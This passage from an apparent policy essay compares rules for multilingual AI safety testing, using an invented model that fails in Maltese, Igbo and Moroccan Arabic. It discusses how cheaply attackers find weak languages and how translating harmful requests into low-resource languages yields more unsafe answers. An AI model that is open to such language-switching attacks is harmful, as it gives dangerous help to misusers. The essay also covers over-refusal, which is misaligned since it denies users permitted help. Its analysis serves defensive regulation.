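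A bigger objection is that the harm often falls on someone other than the buyer. A French bank could reasonably give Igbo no weight and buy the invented model, while a health ministry in Malta would reject it. Neither choice protects a Nigerian user of the public chatbot, or anyone harmed by a weapon that someone else built with the model's help. Letting users choose the groups is a good way to pick a product and could add to a legal minimum, but it can't replace one. Users also couldn't give weight to Moroccan Arabic, because there would be no data for it.

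### Publishing every breakdown

A rule could also set no limit and only require developers to publish all their results by group. This avoids arguments about thresholds while tests are still unreliable, and it often costs developers little. Kanepajs and colleagues favour starting this way. They note that the EU required disclosure of emissions before it set stricter limits on them, and that published results would let customers compare models in the language they care about.

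Voluntary publication has worked badly. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Scores ran from 0 to 3, based on how much detail each gave on topics such as bias and unequal performance. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for work on these topics, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. But developers had reported less over time, especially on bias and environmental impact. One developer told the researchers that such tests often run only if they help sell the product, if they affect business results or "if regulation forces us".

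Reuel and colleagues warn that a duty to publish could produce superficial compliance and burden small developers most. Limiting the duty to the largest models would help reduce that burden. A fixed format would help prevent superficial compliance, particularly if it required developers to list major dialects and write "not tested" beside those they had skipped. The invented model would pass under any publication rule, but readers would see its results in Maltese and Igbo. Under this format, they would also see that it had not been tested in Moroccan Arabic.

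Publishing which languages are weakest could help attackers, but an attacker can easily find a weak language without the developer's table, since 24,000 test requests cost less than $150. A developer that publishes the rates but keeps the test questions private would still protect most of what is sensitive.

### The New Delhi commitments

Governments and companies have so far agreed on less than a duty to publish. At a summit in India in February 2026, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and India's Sarvam AI announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as voluntary.

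According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), the companies promised to study how people use AI and to publish anonymous, combined figures by the next summit. They also promised to improve tests of AI systems across languages, cultures and local uses. On the second promise, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes India's technology ministry as saying that organisations and governments will develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework in which developers describe their own practices.

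None of these accounts mentions a list of languages, a maximum failure rate or a penalty. The developer of the invented model could sign, keep its promises and still release the model unchanged. The promised datasets would help, though, because every other proposal depends on tests in languages like Igbo.

Bhatia and colleagues call the commitments a massive step forward but fear they could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and allow independent testing without legal threats. They also want local experts to help write the tests, because a health test translated from English might barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India. A company could then meet its promise to test in Hindi and still miss questions Hindi speakers are likely to ask.

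Under the first promise, figures on how people use AI would help developers find neglected groups, but they could also unintentionally encourage developers to give each language attention in proportion to its traffic.

### A duty to keep looking

Every proposal so far starts from groups that somebody can already name. Another option is to require developers to keep searching for new groups and to add any that a search or an incident reveals. Similarly, the vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 calls for work on a system's safety to continue after it is in use. For the invented model, this is the only proposal designed to find a problem like the one in Moroccan Arabic. Users might complain, or a search of failed conversations might find a cluster of Moroccan spellings.

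A duty like this is hard to enforce, because when a developer reports no failing groups, a regulator can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the search was half-hearted. It could also punish honesty, since a developer who finds a failing group must fix it, while a competitor who searches less carefully avoids that expense. Relying on incidents to discover groups is unfair, because people have to suffer harm first and those with the least access to journalists or regulators are the least likely to be heard.

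A regulator could specify the work developers must do instead of the outcome they must reach. It could set a minimum number of conversations to examine, require a public record of each search and give developers a fixed period to fix failures in a newly found group without penalty. Independent testers could check for groups that the developer had overlooked. The list of groups would keep growing, so the regulator would also need a rule for removing groups where models no longer fail.

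### How the invented model fares

| Proposal | Result for the model | Maltese and Igbo | Moroccan Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% limit on the average | Passes | Missed | Missed |
| AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Don't cover the model itself | Reported only for some products | Reported only for some products |
| 5% limit in the 24 official EU languages | Fails | Maltese caught, Igbo missed | Missed |
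| Tiers, with a 5% limit even in the lowest | Fails | Both caught | Caught only if the plan includes dialects |
| 5% limit for the worst tested language | Fails | Both caught | Missed |
| At most 5 points worse than English | Fails | Both caught | Missed |
| Groups chosen by users | Depends on the buyer | Caught by buyers who look | Missed |
| Publication without a limit | Passes | Visible | Visible as a blank if the format requires it |
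| New Delhi commitments | Pass | No limit applies | No limit applies |
| Duty to search, with a 5% limit on groups found | Fails | Both caught | May be caught later |

Fixed limits work well for the two languages the developer has tested, but poorly for the dialect it hasn't. A duty to search works well for the dialect but poorly for the two languages, because without a limit it would reveal problems without requiring any particular level of repair. Combining fixed limits with a duty to search therefore works better than using either alone.

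### Equal protection or the least harm

Limits for each group raise a question of fairness that tests can't settle. Suppose the invented model receives 500,000 harmful requests in English and 200 in Maltese. Lowering the unsafe-response rate in English from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 500 unsafe answers. Lowering it in Maltese from 20% to 1% would prevent 38. A developer who wants to prevent as much harm as possible with limited staff should work on English. Someone who thinks every user has an equal claim to protection would object that a Maltese speaker faces 20 times the risk.

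But traffic is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because people who want harmful help can choose the language. If the people behind 10,000 of the English requests used translation software to switch to Maltese, they would get about 2,000 unsafe answers instead of 100. Improving safety in Maltese would then prevent about 1,900 unsafe answers, nearly four times as many as the improvement in English. It would still prevent more if only about one in 400 English requests moved to Maltese.

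So the two principles mostly agree about misuse, and both favour a strict limit in every language where the model can give usable help. They conflict over ordinary mistakes, such as wrong medical advice, because patients don't pick the model's worst language. A reasonable compromise is to set a moderate limit for every group and put any further effort where it helps the most people.

### Refusing more and dropping languages

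The quickest way for a language model to meet a safety limit in Maltese is to refuse every request in Maltese. SMIRK's designers faced the same problem, since a car that braked constantly would never hit a pedestrian. They set separate limits for missed pedestrians and false alarms. A requirement for language models also needs a limit on over-refusal. Testers should measure over-refusal in the same groups as unsafe answers, because a safety measure can work well on average while nearly all its drawbacks fall on one group, as happened with SMIRK's filter.

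Kanepajs and colleagues found no significant tendency for the five models of 2024 to refuse harmless requests more often in languages with less text, so more refusals are not inevitable. But they cite evidence that some defences that need few resources have side effects. Training on examples that a model generated itself led to more refusals of harmless requests, and telling a model to "think in English" can make it less useful in other languages.

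A developer might instead stop supporting a language. In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no developer that had completely cut off a language, although some had restricted features such as image generation. Strict limits would make this more tempting, especially for languages that bring in little money. Public funding for test data would lower the cost of keeping a language, as would a transition period in which a developer could offer it with a clear warning.

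Whether a regulator should accept withdrawal depends on how the developer does it. A developer that removes Maltese from its list of supported languages is honestly warning customers that answers in Maltese may be poor, so it could reasonably be exempt from a limit on wrong answers in that language. But removing Maltese from the list doesn't make the model safer, because the model will still respond to harmful requests in Maltese. The developer should therefore still have to meet limits on dangerous help unless it blocks the language and shows that the block works.
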